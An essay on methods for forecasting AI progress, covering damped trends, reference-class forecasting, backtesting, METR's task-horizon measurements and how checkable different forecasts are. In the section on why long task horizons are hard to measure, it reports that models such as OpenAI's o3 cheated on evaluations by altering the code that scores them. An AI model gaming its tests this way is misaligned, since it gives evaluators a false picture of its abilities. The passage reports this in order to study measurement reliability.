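Another objection is that people don't have complete sets of probabilities in their heads. Asked for the chance that the next president will be a potato, a person might say one in 10⁵⁰ and then change it to one in 10⁴⁰. By the 1/x limit, she should have thought such a large change almost impossible, but she was only making up numbers. Carlsmith accepts that the mathematics is fragile for tiny probabilities. He also says that his own worry varies from day to day, perhaps because he can keep only some of the evidence in mind at once.

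He also worries that people will use consistency as a reason to cling to a bad estimate. If the old figure was wrong, he thinks it is best to say "oops" and move to the better one.

These objections limit what a single revision can prove. According to Saks, Ajeya Cotra's median date for transformative AI moved from about 2052 to about 2040 between 2020 and 2022. She may have been responding sensibly to surprising evidence or correcting an earlier mistake. A long run of revisions in the same direction is more suspicious, and analysts can test for it. A forecaster writing today should decide in advance how much each anticipated improvement would change her forecast, and include that effect now, weighted by the improvement's present probability.

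### Damping a trend

Forecasters who extend a measured trend often have no list of separate improvements to multiply. They can discount the growth rate instead. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, proposed a way to make a trend fade the further ahead the forecast goes:

forecast for m steps ahead = S + (φ + φ² + … + φᵐ) × T

Here S is the current level, T is the current growth per step, and φ (phi) is the damping factor. If φ = 1, the trend continues in a straight line, and if φ = 0, the forecast is "no change". If φ = 0.9, the first step counts as 0.9 of a step, the second as 0.81, and so on. Twelve steps of growth then count as about 6.5, and the total never exceeds nine steps however far ahead the forecast goes.

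The choice of φ matters a lot. *Trend methods*, a textbook chapter, gives a usual range of 0.8 to 0.98. Twelve steps count as 3.7 steps when φ is 0.8 and as 10.5 when it is 0.98. Gardner and McKenzie use a computer to choose the value that best fits each series' past data.

They tested the method on 1,001 series from an earlier forecasting competition, mostly business, economic and population data. For each series they held back the latest observations, up to 18 of them, and forecast these from the rest. The average errors, as percentages of the true values, were:

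| Steps ahead | Straight-line trend | Damped trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 19.7% | 17.9% |
| 12 | 19.9% | 16.7% |
| 18 | 24.8% | 21.7% |

Damping therefore helped most at longer horizons, but the median error over all horizons fell only from 8.8% to 8.4%.

The method continued to perform well. Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, reports that it cut the cost of an inventory of spare parts by 7%, or $30 million, compared with a method that assumed no trend. He knew of only one study in which another method had beaten it, the M3 competition, which used 3,003 series. When Gardner and McKenzie (2009), in *Why the damped trend works*, fitted their method to those series, the fitted model included some damping in 84% of them under one set-up and 70% under another.

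Damping lowers a forecast too much when a trend is strong and steady. A rival system by Rudolf Lewandowski damped every series, and its long-range forecasts fell well below the data whenever growth continued. In a smaller sample from the 1985 test, most of the annual series had strong trends, and the computer damped only about 20% of them. AI measures look more like those series than like noisy monthly sales. But strong growth doesn't guarantee that a trend will continue without slowing. In the M3 data, the computer damped 71% of the annual series under one set-up and 57% under the other.

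Task horizons grow by doubling, so a forecaster should damp the number of doublings, not the hours. Suppose a 4-hour horizon doubles every four months. The undamped trend gives 32 hours after a year. With φ = 0.9 applied each month, the forecast is about 12 hours, and the horizon never passes about 19 hours. A forecaster who chose 0.9 because it sounded cautious has predicted, probably without noticing, that progress will almost stop. The same factor applied once a year would lower the one-year forecast much less. The factor should come from the data, but AI series are often too short to estimate it precisely.

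### Learning from similar projects

People often underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the *planning fallacy*. It happens because planners think through the steps of their own project and leave out the ordinary problems that delayed similar ones.

*Reference-class forecasting*, which Bent Flyvbjerg developed for large construction projects, corrects for this. The forecaster checks how far forecasts for similar past projects missed, and adjusts her own by about that much. *Golden rule of forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015) cites a Flyvbjerg study of 62 large rail projects, whose planners had overestimated first-year demand by a median of 96%. A planner who expects 10 million passengers should therefore start from about 5 million, and change that only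 for good reasons.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend a related method, *structured analogies*. Between five and 20 experts independently list similar past situations, rate how similar each is to the present one, and report how it ended. The forecast is the most common outcome among the experts' top-rated analogies. In a study of eight conflicts, such as takeover battles and labour disputes, this reduced errors by 25% compared with guessing, and by 39% for experts who could think of at least two analogies. In a study of software costs, two teams that recalled similar projects in detail made errors 82% smaller than five teams that recalled none and estimated the total directly. Two teams is a very small sample, but software development is at least close to AI.

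It is hard to choose which class of past forecasts to compare an AI forecast with. Named techniques in the chip industry often arrived years later than forecast, which would suggest a heavy discount, but the industry's forecast of half-pitch was nearly right, which would suggest almost none. A forecast that AI companies will solve long-term memory in a particular way belongs with the techniques, while a forecast that a benchmark score will keep rising belongs with measured quantities like half-pitch. That second class also includes clock speed, which fell short of its forecast.

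Adjusting a forecast by the record of similar projects discounts it too much when the forecast already includes the usual delays. A developer's plan to deliver a system in two years tends to slip, but a trend in task horizons is based on what developers actually delivered, so adding the average overrun would count past delays twice. Rail planners may also have had a motive to exaggerate demand that someone extending a published series lacks. Finally, a comparison with announced projects leaves out discoveries that nobody announced in advance, such as deep learning, which make some capabilities arrive sooner.

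### The rule of conservatism

Armstrong and colleagues offer a more general rule, which is to be conservative. By their final definition, a forecast is conservative if it agrees with everything known about the situation and about forecasting methods. They had first defined it as predicting less change when uncertainty is high, but they dropped that definition because predicting less change is sometimes less cautious. For example, if a shop cuts the price of baked beans by 20%, nobody who knows how customers respond to prices should predict unchanged sales.

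They turned the rule into a checklist of 28 guidelines and found 105 papers with relevant experiments, of which 102 supported it. Following a guideline reduced error by 31% on average. *Golden Rule of forecasting rearticulated* (2015), a reply to critics, gives the same result as a 44% increase in error from breaking a guideline.

These averages rest on little evidence for the guidelines that matter most here. Eight papers support damping a trend when the series is variable or unstable, with an average gain of 12%. Only one paper, which found a 43% gain, supports damping it when the forecast covers a longer period than the data. METR's record of task horizons starts in 2019, so that guideline would apply to a forecast made in 2026 for any date after about 2033.

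Gardner thinks it is too cautious. He forecasts how many frequent-flyer miles airline customers will redeem, and mergers or policy changes often leave him with only a short period of relevant data. He may still have strong reasons to expect growth to last longer than that period. Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a golden rule?*, accept the main ideas but warn against applying the rule automatically, because no single extrapolation method suits every problem.

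The rule is most useful against the claim that "this time is different". Armstrong and colleagues allow the claim but ask for evidence, recalling investors who believed it in one bubble after another. A forecast that AI will soon speed up its own development should include such evidence.

The rule leads to too large a discount when a forecaster treats an unusual prediction as unscientific. In 2007 Green and Armstrong checked the UN climate panel's forecasts of man-made warming against a similar list and found that the panel had broken 72 of 89 principles. Armstrong and colleagues still called its methods invalid in 2015. The planet has kept warming, as the physics behind those forecasts implied it would. Poor marks on a checklist are a weak reason to reject a forecast that has a well-tested theory behind it, though few AI forecasts have one.

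### Averaging a fast trend with a slow one

When growth has recently sped up, a forecaster has to decide which rate to extend. Saks points out that the forecast date for AI systems that can do weeks or months of work moves by years depending on which part of METR's record the forecaster uses. A natural compromise is to average the rates.

Suppose a task horizon doubled every seven months in the older data and has doubled every four months since. Over two years the slow rate multiplies it by 11 and the fast rate by 64. The average depends on what the forecaster averages:

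- the doubling times (5.5 months) give a factor of about 21
- the growth rates (one doubling every 5.1 months) give about 26
- the two final results give about 37

She should also check that the slow rate comes only from the older data. If it covers the whole record, it already includes the recent speed-up, so the average counts the recent months twice.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend moving a short-term trend towards the long-term one when the two point in different directions, but they list no study that tested this. Gardner knows of no evidence for it either. He notes that every lasting change of pace first looks like a short-term departure from the long-term trend. Pulling a forecast back towards the old trend makes it too high when a product's sales level off after years of growth, and too low when growth speeds up for good. Benjamin Todd found the second error when he reviewed AI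 forecasts he had made by averaging two trends.

Some indirect evidence supports splitting the difference. The method that beat the damped trend in the M3 competition turned out to be equivalent to using half the slope of a straight line fitted to the data, which in effect averages the trend with no growth. But most of the M3 series were far less steady than AI measures have been, and half the slope is a poor guess for a series that has kept doubling for years.

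It is better to weight the two rates by how likely the faster pace is to last. Equal weights are right only if that chance is about even. A forecaster who can name a lasting cause of the speed-up, such as a new training method that still has room to grow, should lean towards the fast rate. If the cause was a rise in spending that companies can't repeat, she should lean towards the slow one.

She should also be careful about combining this with the other rules. Halving a trend's slope and then damping it at 0.9 reduces twelve steps of growth to about three. If she made both cuts because she doubted the recent pace would last, she has discounted the forecast twice for the same reason.

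## Testing how far ahead a forecast can be trusted

A forecast usually deserves less trust the further ahead it extends, because continuing a trend for ten years assumes much more that hasn't happened yet than continuing it for three months. If the target dates of enough past forecasts have passed, analysts can measure how quickly a method's accuracy falls with distance. If none have passed, they can still check whether the forecaster changes her mind sensibly.

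### Skill at each horizon

*Skill* is the share of a baseline's error that a method removes:

skill = 1 − (method's average squared error / baseline's average squared error)

A perfect method has a skill of 1, and a method that only matches the baseline has a skill of 0. The analyst groups past forecasts by how far ahead they were made and works out the skill of each group. Suppose a forecaster's average squared error is 0.2 at one year, 0.9 at two and 1.6 at three, while the baseline's is 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Her skill falls from 0.75 to 0.25 and then to just below zero, so her three-year forecasts are no better than the baseline, even though her one-year forecasts are much better.

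With few forecasts, a skill of 0.25 could be luck. The economists Jörg Breitung and Malte Knüppel developed statistical tests for this in *How Far Can We Forecast?* (2021). At each horizon, they compare the forecasts' squared errors with the variance of the outcomes around their average. If the errors are no smaller, the forecasts have no *predictive content*, and a reader would do as well using the average. A related test checks whether outcomes tended to be higher when forecasts were higher. The analyst starts with the shortest horizon and moves outward until she can no longer rule out that the forecasts are uninformative. Breitung and Knüppel found that professional economists' survey forecasts of the main economic variables were barely informative beyond two to four quarters.

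The analyst would have to apply this test to forecasts of the growth rate, such as the number of doublings in each half-year, rather than to forecasts of raw task horizons. A quantity that keeps doubling has no stable average, so almost any rising forecast of it would pass.

She would also have very few separate trials. METR's series starts in 2019, and seven years contain only three two-year periods that don't overlap. Two forecasts made a month apart, each looking two years ahead, share 23 of their 24 months, so a hundred such forecasts may provide little more evidence than three separate ones.

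### Backtests and hindsight

A backtest produces past forecasts when nobody made them at the time. It has four steps:

1. Choose a past date and discard everything that became known later.
2. Fit the method to what is left, and forecast several horizons.
3. Compare the forecasts with what happened, and with a baseline.
4. Move the date forward and repeat, keeping the errors at each horizon separate.

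When testing a forecasting method on past data, it is hard to exclude everything that became known later. Organisations revise old data. Analysts choose a series because it grew impressively, then show that a growth trend would have predicted it. They may also try several methods and report the one that worked. If the forecaster is a language model, its training data may contain the answer.

A backtest can use a measure that didn't exist when the forecast would have been made, as is the case with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI estimates that the index grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024. Starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130 in June 2024, a forecast using that rate would have predicted about 139 for August 2025. GPT-5 scored 150 that month, so the forecast would have been 11 points too low, or roughly two doublings of the task horizon. But nobody could have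 made this forecast in June 2024, because Epoch AI launched the index in 2025 and used these two models to fix its scale. The backtest is still good evidence that growth sped up, but it is weaker evidence of how a real forecaster would have done, since she would have had to choose a measure without knowing which one would become popular.

### How quickly errors grow

J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond backtested trends in 53 technologies, mostly records of falling costs, in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a fixed amount each year plus a random shock. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m years of data, the variance of the error is then roughly

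σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the typical size of one year's shock. The τ is there because shocks add up over the years of the forecast. The τ²/m is there because the forecaster has only estimated the yearly change, and a small mistake in it grows with every year she extends it. When τ equals m, the two terms are equal. Beyond that point, most of the error comes from not knowing the trend's true rate.

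The formula can be applied to task horizons with a rough value for σ. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Those are about 1.7, 2.0 and 2.7 doublings a year, so half a doubling is a reasonable guess for σ. The typical error is then:

| Years ahead | Trend fitted to 7 years | Trend fitted to 2 years |
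|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 1.4 | factor of 1.5 |
| 3 | factor of 2.0 | factor of 2.6 |
| 5 | factor of 2.8 | factor of 4.3 |

About a third of forecasts should miss by more than this margin. Using only the last two years of data makes a one-year forecast slightly less accurate and a five-year forecast much less accurate. It may still be the right choice if the older data come from a slower period that has ended.

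These error estimates are probably too small. Farmer and Lafond found that shocks in one year partly carry over to the next, which makes errors larger. They also started with 66 technologies and dropped those that had not clearly improved. And the formula assumes that the underlying rate never changes, so it would not have predicted that processor speeds were about to level off.

### Tests that need no outcome

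The dates given in most forecasts of human-level AI have not arrived, but forecasters have revised these forecasts many times. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a test of forecast revisions in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987). If a forecaster uses all her information, her past revisions should not help anyone predict her next one. If revisions in one direction tend to precede more in the same direction, she is probably reacting too slowly to news.

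The test has to measure the size of the forecast's moves as well as how often it moved up or down, because a sensible forecaster can expect small moves in one direction and, rarely, a large move in the other, as in Carlsmith's boat example. It also needs many forecasts, because the history of a single forecast may not contain the rare large move.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) provides a test of whether a forecaster revises her probabilities too much. It measures uncertainty about a yes-or-no event as p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when the probability is 50%. If she updates correctly, the squared changes in her probability should add up, on average, to the fall in her uncertainty. Suppose she goes from 50% to 70%, back to 50%, up to 70% and back to 50%. The squared changes add up to 0.16, but she is as uncertain as when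 she started. This could happen once to a good forecaster, but if it happens across many questions, she is reacting to noise, for example by raising her estimate at every product launch and lowering it a month later.

Neither test measures accuracy. Someone who says 50% forever and ignores all news passes both.

A simpler test is whether the forecast date moves later as time passes. For *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and there was no clear difference between experts and non-experts. People in different decades had different evidence, so it is suspicious that so many predicted AI would arrive a similar number of years away.

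But a forecaster can move her date back without having made a mistake. Suppose she thinks AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't arrived already. Her median is then always about 6.6 years away. She gives a 59% chance that AI won't arrive in the next five years, and if it doesn't, her median date will move back by five years. To judge an old forecast, the analyst needs to know what probability it gave to AI arriving by now. Someone who gave it 90% made a bad forecast. Most of the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected were single dates with no probabilities, so the analyst can't check them this way.

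The median forecast on Metaculus has moved in the other direction. In 2020 it put general AI about 50 years away, but by December 2024 it had moved to 2031, almost 40 years earlier, according to Benjamin Todd's 2025 review of AI forecasts. By Nordhaus's test, this would count against the forecasters if they made the change in many steps, since anyone who noticed the pattern could have updated sooner. The change could also have been a fair response to surprising progress, but such surprises should be rare. If forecasters in 2020 gave a 10% chance of arrival by 2031, then by Carlsmith's limit they should have seen at most a one-in-five chance of ever raising that estimate to 50%.

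### METR's trend since March 2025

METR published its trend in March 2025, so later models test the trend on data not used to fit it. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% task horizon of about 50 minutes. The table extends this horizon using two doubling times: seven months, which METR found for the whole period since 2019, and four months, which is close to the pace of the newest models.

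| Model | Months ahead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 | 1 h 25 min | 2 h 7 min | 2 h 17 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2 h | 4 h | 4 h 49 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 2 h 35 min | 6 h | 12 h |

The seven-month trend was too low each time, and its error grew from about 0.7 doublings to 2.2. It still beat a forecast of "no change", which would have missed by roughly twice as many doublings. The four-month trend was much more accurate, but it too was low at the end, by a full doubling.

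Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. The four-month forecast falls inside that interval, and the seven-month forecast falls well below it. METR had changed its tasks by then, but that explains little of the gap, since the change raised its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 only from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. The table also includes only record-setting models, some of which may have set records partly through lucky measurements.

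Some forecasts made in 2025 were too high. ryan_greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that horizons might reach about 8 hours by August 2025, because companies were greatly increasing reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The companies did increase it, and they completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's, but GPT-5's horizon was little more than two hours. A forecaster who had discounted the prediction only for the chance that the larger training runs wouldn't happen would have discounted it too little.

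### Three forecasts for November 2026

METR (2026) published new estimates in January 2026, based on a larger set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. A forecaster could start from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025 and extend the trend by a year. The answer depends on which part of the record she uses:

| Trend fitted to data since | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
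| 2024 | 89 days | about 93 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | about 37 hours |
| 2019 | 196 days | about 19 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months after the starting date. The three trends predict roughly 9.5, 8 and 7 hours for that date, and METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours includes all three, so it rules out none of them. Even after a full year, the highest forecast is only about five times the lowest, while the interval for this one model spans a factor of 13. Measuring several models would narrow the range, but less than independent measurements would, because the models all attempt the same tasks.

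All three forecasts are also above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements, so when they were new, there was no good way to tell which would be right.

The 80% horizon is shorter, so the tasks can measure it for longer. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads METR's chart as showing an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026. He also reports Todd's estimate that the best models can now complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That is close to the middle forecast, but Todd inferred it from Anthropic's version of the ECI, so using it to confirm the trend would mean checking one extrapolation against another.

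METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) on 20 November 2026, and the rest of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse where the work needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

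The update therefore supports the forecast that growth would continue, at least on tasks with answers that a computer can check. It is less useful for choosing between 19, 37 and 93 hours, because those figures refer to the old tasks. A change of tasks can alter the apparent rate of progress even when the models stay the same. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models that METR had measured on both its original tasks and Time Horizon 1.1. One doubling on the old tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones. At that rate, a doubling time of seven months on the old tasks would become 5.8 months on the new ones. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 1.02 to 1.39, so the true effect could be tiny or nearly twice as large as estimated.

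### Why long task horizons are hard to measure

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so the results gave little evidence of where its ability ended, and the upper end of its interval is therefore very high. Lee quotes David Rein of METR as saying that the organisation really means it when it calls the measurement "extremely noisy".

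The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain. Time Horizon 1.1 includes 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had completed only 5 of them under timed conditions, and METR relied on estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to see how much this uncertainty matters. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, and allowing for uncertainty in it widened the confidence intervals for task horizons by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person's time and another's would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

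The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, but the growth from one model to the next stays the same. Errors that increase with task length are more serious. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

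Cheating makes the measurements less certain too. A model may satisfy the automatic scorer without doing the task, for example by changing the code that measures its score. In 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at a set of long machine-learning tasks, and in under 1% of attempts at a larger set of mostly shorter tasks. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, succeeds without cheating in four, cheats in three and fails in three. Its success rate is 70% if METR counts the cheating as success, 40% if it counts the cheating as failure, and 57% if it leaves those attempts out. The choice decides whether tasks of that length are above or below the model's 50% horizon. This choice matters most for long tasks, where there are few attempts.

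Even a precise horizon might be a poor guide to ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. He notes that METR itself says its tasks need no cooperation with others and seldom limit resources or punish mistakes. He thinks we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

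Data from inside AI companies give this objection some support. After adjusting for impossible tasks and faulty tools, Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks about 16 minutes long. Horizons extrapolated from the ECI and METR's data are 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because experts may do familiar work up to ten times faster than METR's testers, so the same task counts as shorter. He finds a gap of more than 100 times for the original AI 2027 scenario, which assumed that each doubling of the horizon would come faster than the last.

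Naam also says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Growth appears faster at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that estimated success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By October, the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time had more than doubled in seven months. This is OpenAI's own estimate, and researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. But it suggests that METR's trend is a poor guide to how long a task a company can safely hand over, and a better guide to how quickly that length is growing, at least where occasional success is enough.

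### Whether the growth is exponential

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data fit a levelling-off curve just as well as an exponential one. They fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Its *inflection point*, where growth in hours starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. The curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

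That comparison favours the S-curve unfairly, as Ge and colleagues partly acknowledge. They chose their curve to minimise errors in the horizon itself, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives small and large horizons equal weight. The S-curve also has three adjustable numbers, while the exponential has two. Both curves' errors were measured on the data used to fit them, so they don't measure forecasting skill.

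Later models provide a better test. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and GPT-5, from August, had one of 137 minutes. If the curve passes between them at its inflection point in June, its ceiling is about four hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, was above that, though with a wide interval. For Claude Opus 4.6, even the low end of the interval is 5 hours. The new tasks may have raised that figure a little, but not enough to explain why it exceeds the curve's ceiling.

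The growth rate in 2025 also counts against it. At the inflection point of such a curve, the percentage growth rate is half its early value, so doublings should have been taking about twice as long by June 2025. Greenblatt found that they were taking less time than before.

These results don't refute a more elaborate model by Ge and colleagues, which multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for *reasoning*, the training that teaches models to work through a problem in steps before answering. The curves' inflection points fall in November 2024 and June 2026. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several such curves can look exponential for as long as new ones keep starting, and then level off. On this view, extending METR's trend means forecasting that new breakthroughs will keep arriving on time. Ge and colleagues don't claim to know that the breakthroughs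 will stop, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. One could test their model by fixing its parameters now and comparing its forecasts with METR's for AI models released after 2026.

In another reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used results from 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task is for AI. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount with each doubling of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Their estimates also predicted held-out results better than METR's method did.

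This gives some evidence for the complaint in Lewis's *General capability* (2026) that measures of AI ability lack equal steps. But models crossed most of the flat region, where doublings were easier, between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and December 2024, when o1 had one of about 40 minutes. Progress in that period therefore looked faster than it was. Each doubling since then has been harder, yet doublings have not slowed down, which if anything strengthens the case that progress sped up after 2024. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

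Epoch AI also found faster progress on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and companies have concentrated their training. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed one. These results give some support for using the 89-day doubling time to forecast progress in software, but much less for using it to forecast progress in work that is hard to check.

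### How much depends on one source

Many forecasts of AI progress appear to agree because they use the same measurements. Costa collected public evidence on 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Of the 71 quantitative results, 52 came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. Weighted by how much each source contributed, the record was equivalent to fewer than two equally contributing sources. If METR's tasks are unusually favourable to AI, all forecasts based on those tasks will share the error, however many people make such forecasts. Costa chose the systems and results himself, so the exact share applies only to his collection.

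He also checked whether the record could support forecasts based on computing power instead of time. Such forecasts require systems with a known training computation and a known task horizon, and only seven of the 62 had both. Companies had not disclosed enough to estimate the computation for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one from 2026. METR had published no horizon for any of the 35 open-weight systems, whose files anyone can download. Seven systems are enough to draw a line, but too few to separate the effect of computation from the effects of better algorithms or the passage of time.

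Measuring more models on both the old and new tests would help. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% change in the apparent rate of progress would take about 31 models measured on both versions of METR's tasks. When METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, it re-measured 14 of its 33 earlier models. Companies had withdrawn some of the others, and some of the oldest models could not use the new software without major changes.

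## Why some forecasts can be checked and others hardly at all

Task horizons are hard to measure, but METR at least publishes them, and a forecaster can compare her numbers with METR's within months. Nothing comparable exists for whether a future AI system will be safe, or whether a law prevented a disaster. *Verifiability* is how soon and how clearly people can check a forecast against what happened, and who is able to do it. It depends on six questions:

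1. Does the outcome have a clear definition?
2. How long is the wait?
3. How many similar cases are there?
4. Who can see the data?
5. Does the claim concern something that nobody will observe?
6. Does the forecast change the outcome?

### The six questions

A forecasting question is defined clearly enough if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. Many AI questions fail this test. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Nuño Sempere reports that the forecaster Misha Yagudin knows of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Even "leading lab" took some work to define. Sempere's group settled on any lab that, in the past two years, had trained a model with at least a hundredth of the computation of the largest training run up to that time. Forecasters can also ask several overlapping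 questions and combine the answers into an index, but this takes more work, and answering near-identical questions is dull.

Forecasters improve by finding out where they went wrong, so a long wait for the answer delays their learning. They also need many cases. According to *The forecasting proficiency test*, a newsletter article by a participant in a large forecasting tournament, it takes about 100 questions to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones. Rare events require far more questions. Sempere gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. There is an 82% chance that it won't happen in the next ten years, and if it doesn't, a forecaster who said 0% every year will score better than one who correctly said 2%.

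A forecast may also be hard to check for lack of good data. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that the necessary information may be secret, hard to find or untrustworthy, and that a government agency may stop measuring the relevant quantity before the forecast comes due.

Some claims concern a *counterfactual*, what would have happened under other conditions. For example, a forecast that a safety law will halve the number of accidents compares the world with the law to a world without it, and only one of those will exist. Researchers can estimate the difference if many countries pass similar laws at different times, but they can't do this for a single worldwide event.

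Finally, a forecast can change what it predicts. If a forecaster warns of a high risk, people may act to reduce it, and then the warning looks wrong. Sempere calls this a "prevention paradox". The forecaster could instead estimate what the risk would be if nobody acted, but once people act, nobody can score that forecast. A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts, as may have happened when chipmakers organised their research around the industry's roadmap.

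### Eight kinds of forecast compared

The entries below are rough judgements, and individual questions can be easier or harder to check than is typical of their field.

| Forecasts of | Clear definition? | Wait | Similar cases | Who sees the data | Counterfactual? | Changes the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Yes | Days | Thousands | Everyone | No | No |
| Geopolitics | Usually | Months to decades | Few to many | Mostly public | For policy effects | Sometimes |
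| Technology costs | Mostly | Years | Dozens | Partly public | No | A little |
| AI benchmark scores | Yes | Months | Many, but related | Mostly public | No | A little |
| AI in real work | Partly | Years | Many | Mostly employers | For AI's effect | A little |
| AI-driven research inside companies | Partly | Months to years | A few companies | The companies | For AI's effect | Possibly |
| Alignment of future systems | Not yet | Unknown | None yet | Mostly developers | Partly | Probably |
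| Human extinction | Yes | Decades or more | None | Nobody, if it happens | For averted risks | Probably |

Weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained. In Brier's early check they were badly overconfident, but with decades of daily feedback, their rain forecasts became well calibrated. Forecasts for the next three to ten days, however, have gained only roughly one day of useful range per decade, despite satellites and far faster computers. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow until they spoil the forecast within weeks. Quick checking therefore teaches forecasters how far ahead their forecasts are useful, but it doesn't make the distant future predictable.

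In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, known for studying the errors of expert intuition, and Gary Klein, known for studying its successes, agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must contain regular patterns, and the expert must have had a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighters and doctors often meet both conditions. Larrick and Feiler note in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience can't provide accurate feedback if the task is unpredictable. An AI researcher who has run hundreds of experiments may have excellent intuitions about which one will work next week. But she has had almost no feedback on forecasts for the next decade, so her experience gives much less reason to trust those.

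Farmer and Lafond could backtest cost trends because prices are often public and there are dozens of technologies to compare. But the price of computing power is hard to define. Sempere notes that the number of operations a chip performs depends on their numerical precision, and on whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one operation or two. The cost in dollars is also unclear when a chipmaker invests a billion dollars in a start-up that spends the money on the chipmaker's own chips.

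AI benchmark scores arrive quickly and usually have clear definitions, though results for different models on the same tasks aren't independent. It is harder to measure how much real work AI has automated, partly because new technology can change the work instead of automating it as it was. In Sempere's examples, a restaurant owner might design a new menu around what machines can cook, and portable music players changed how people listen to music without automating concert halls. Employers hold most of the data on such changes, and to find AI's effect they would also need to know how much their staff would have produced without it.

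Forecasts about AI research inside AI companies are hard to check because there are only a few companies to compare, and outsiders see little of their data. The public version of METR's report on Anthropic, for instance, has parts redacted. Checking a claim that AI has doubled the pace of research also requires estimating how fast the work would have gone without AI.

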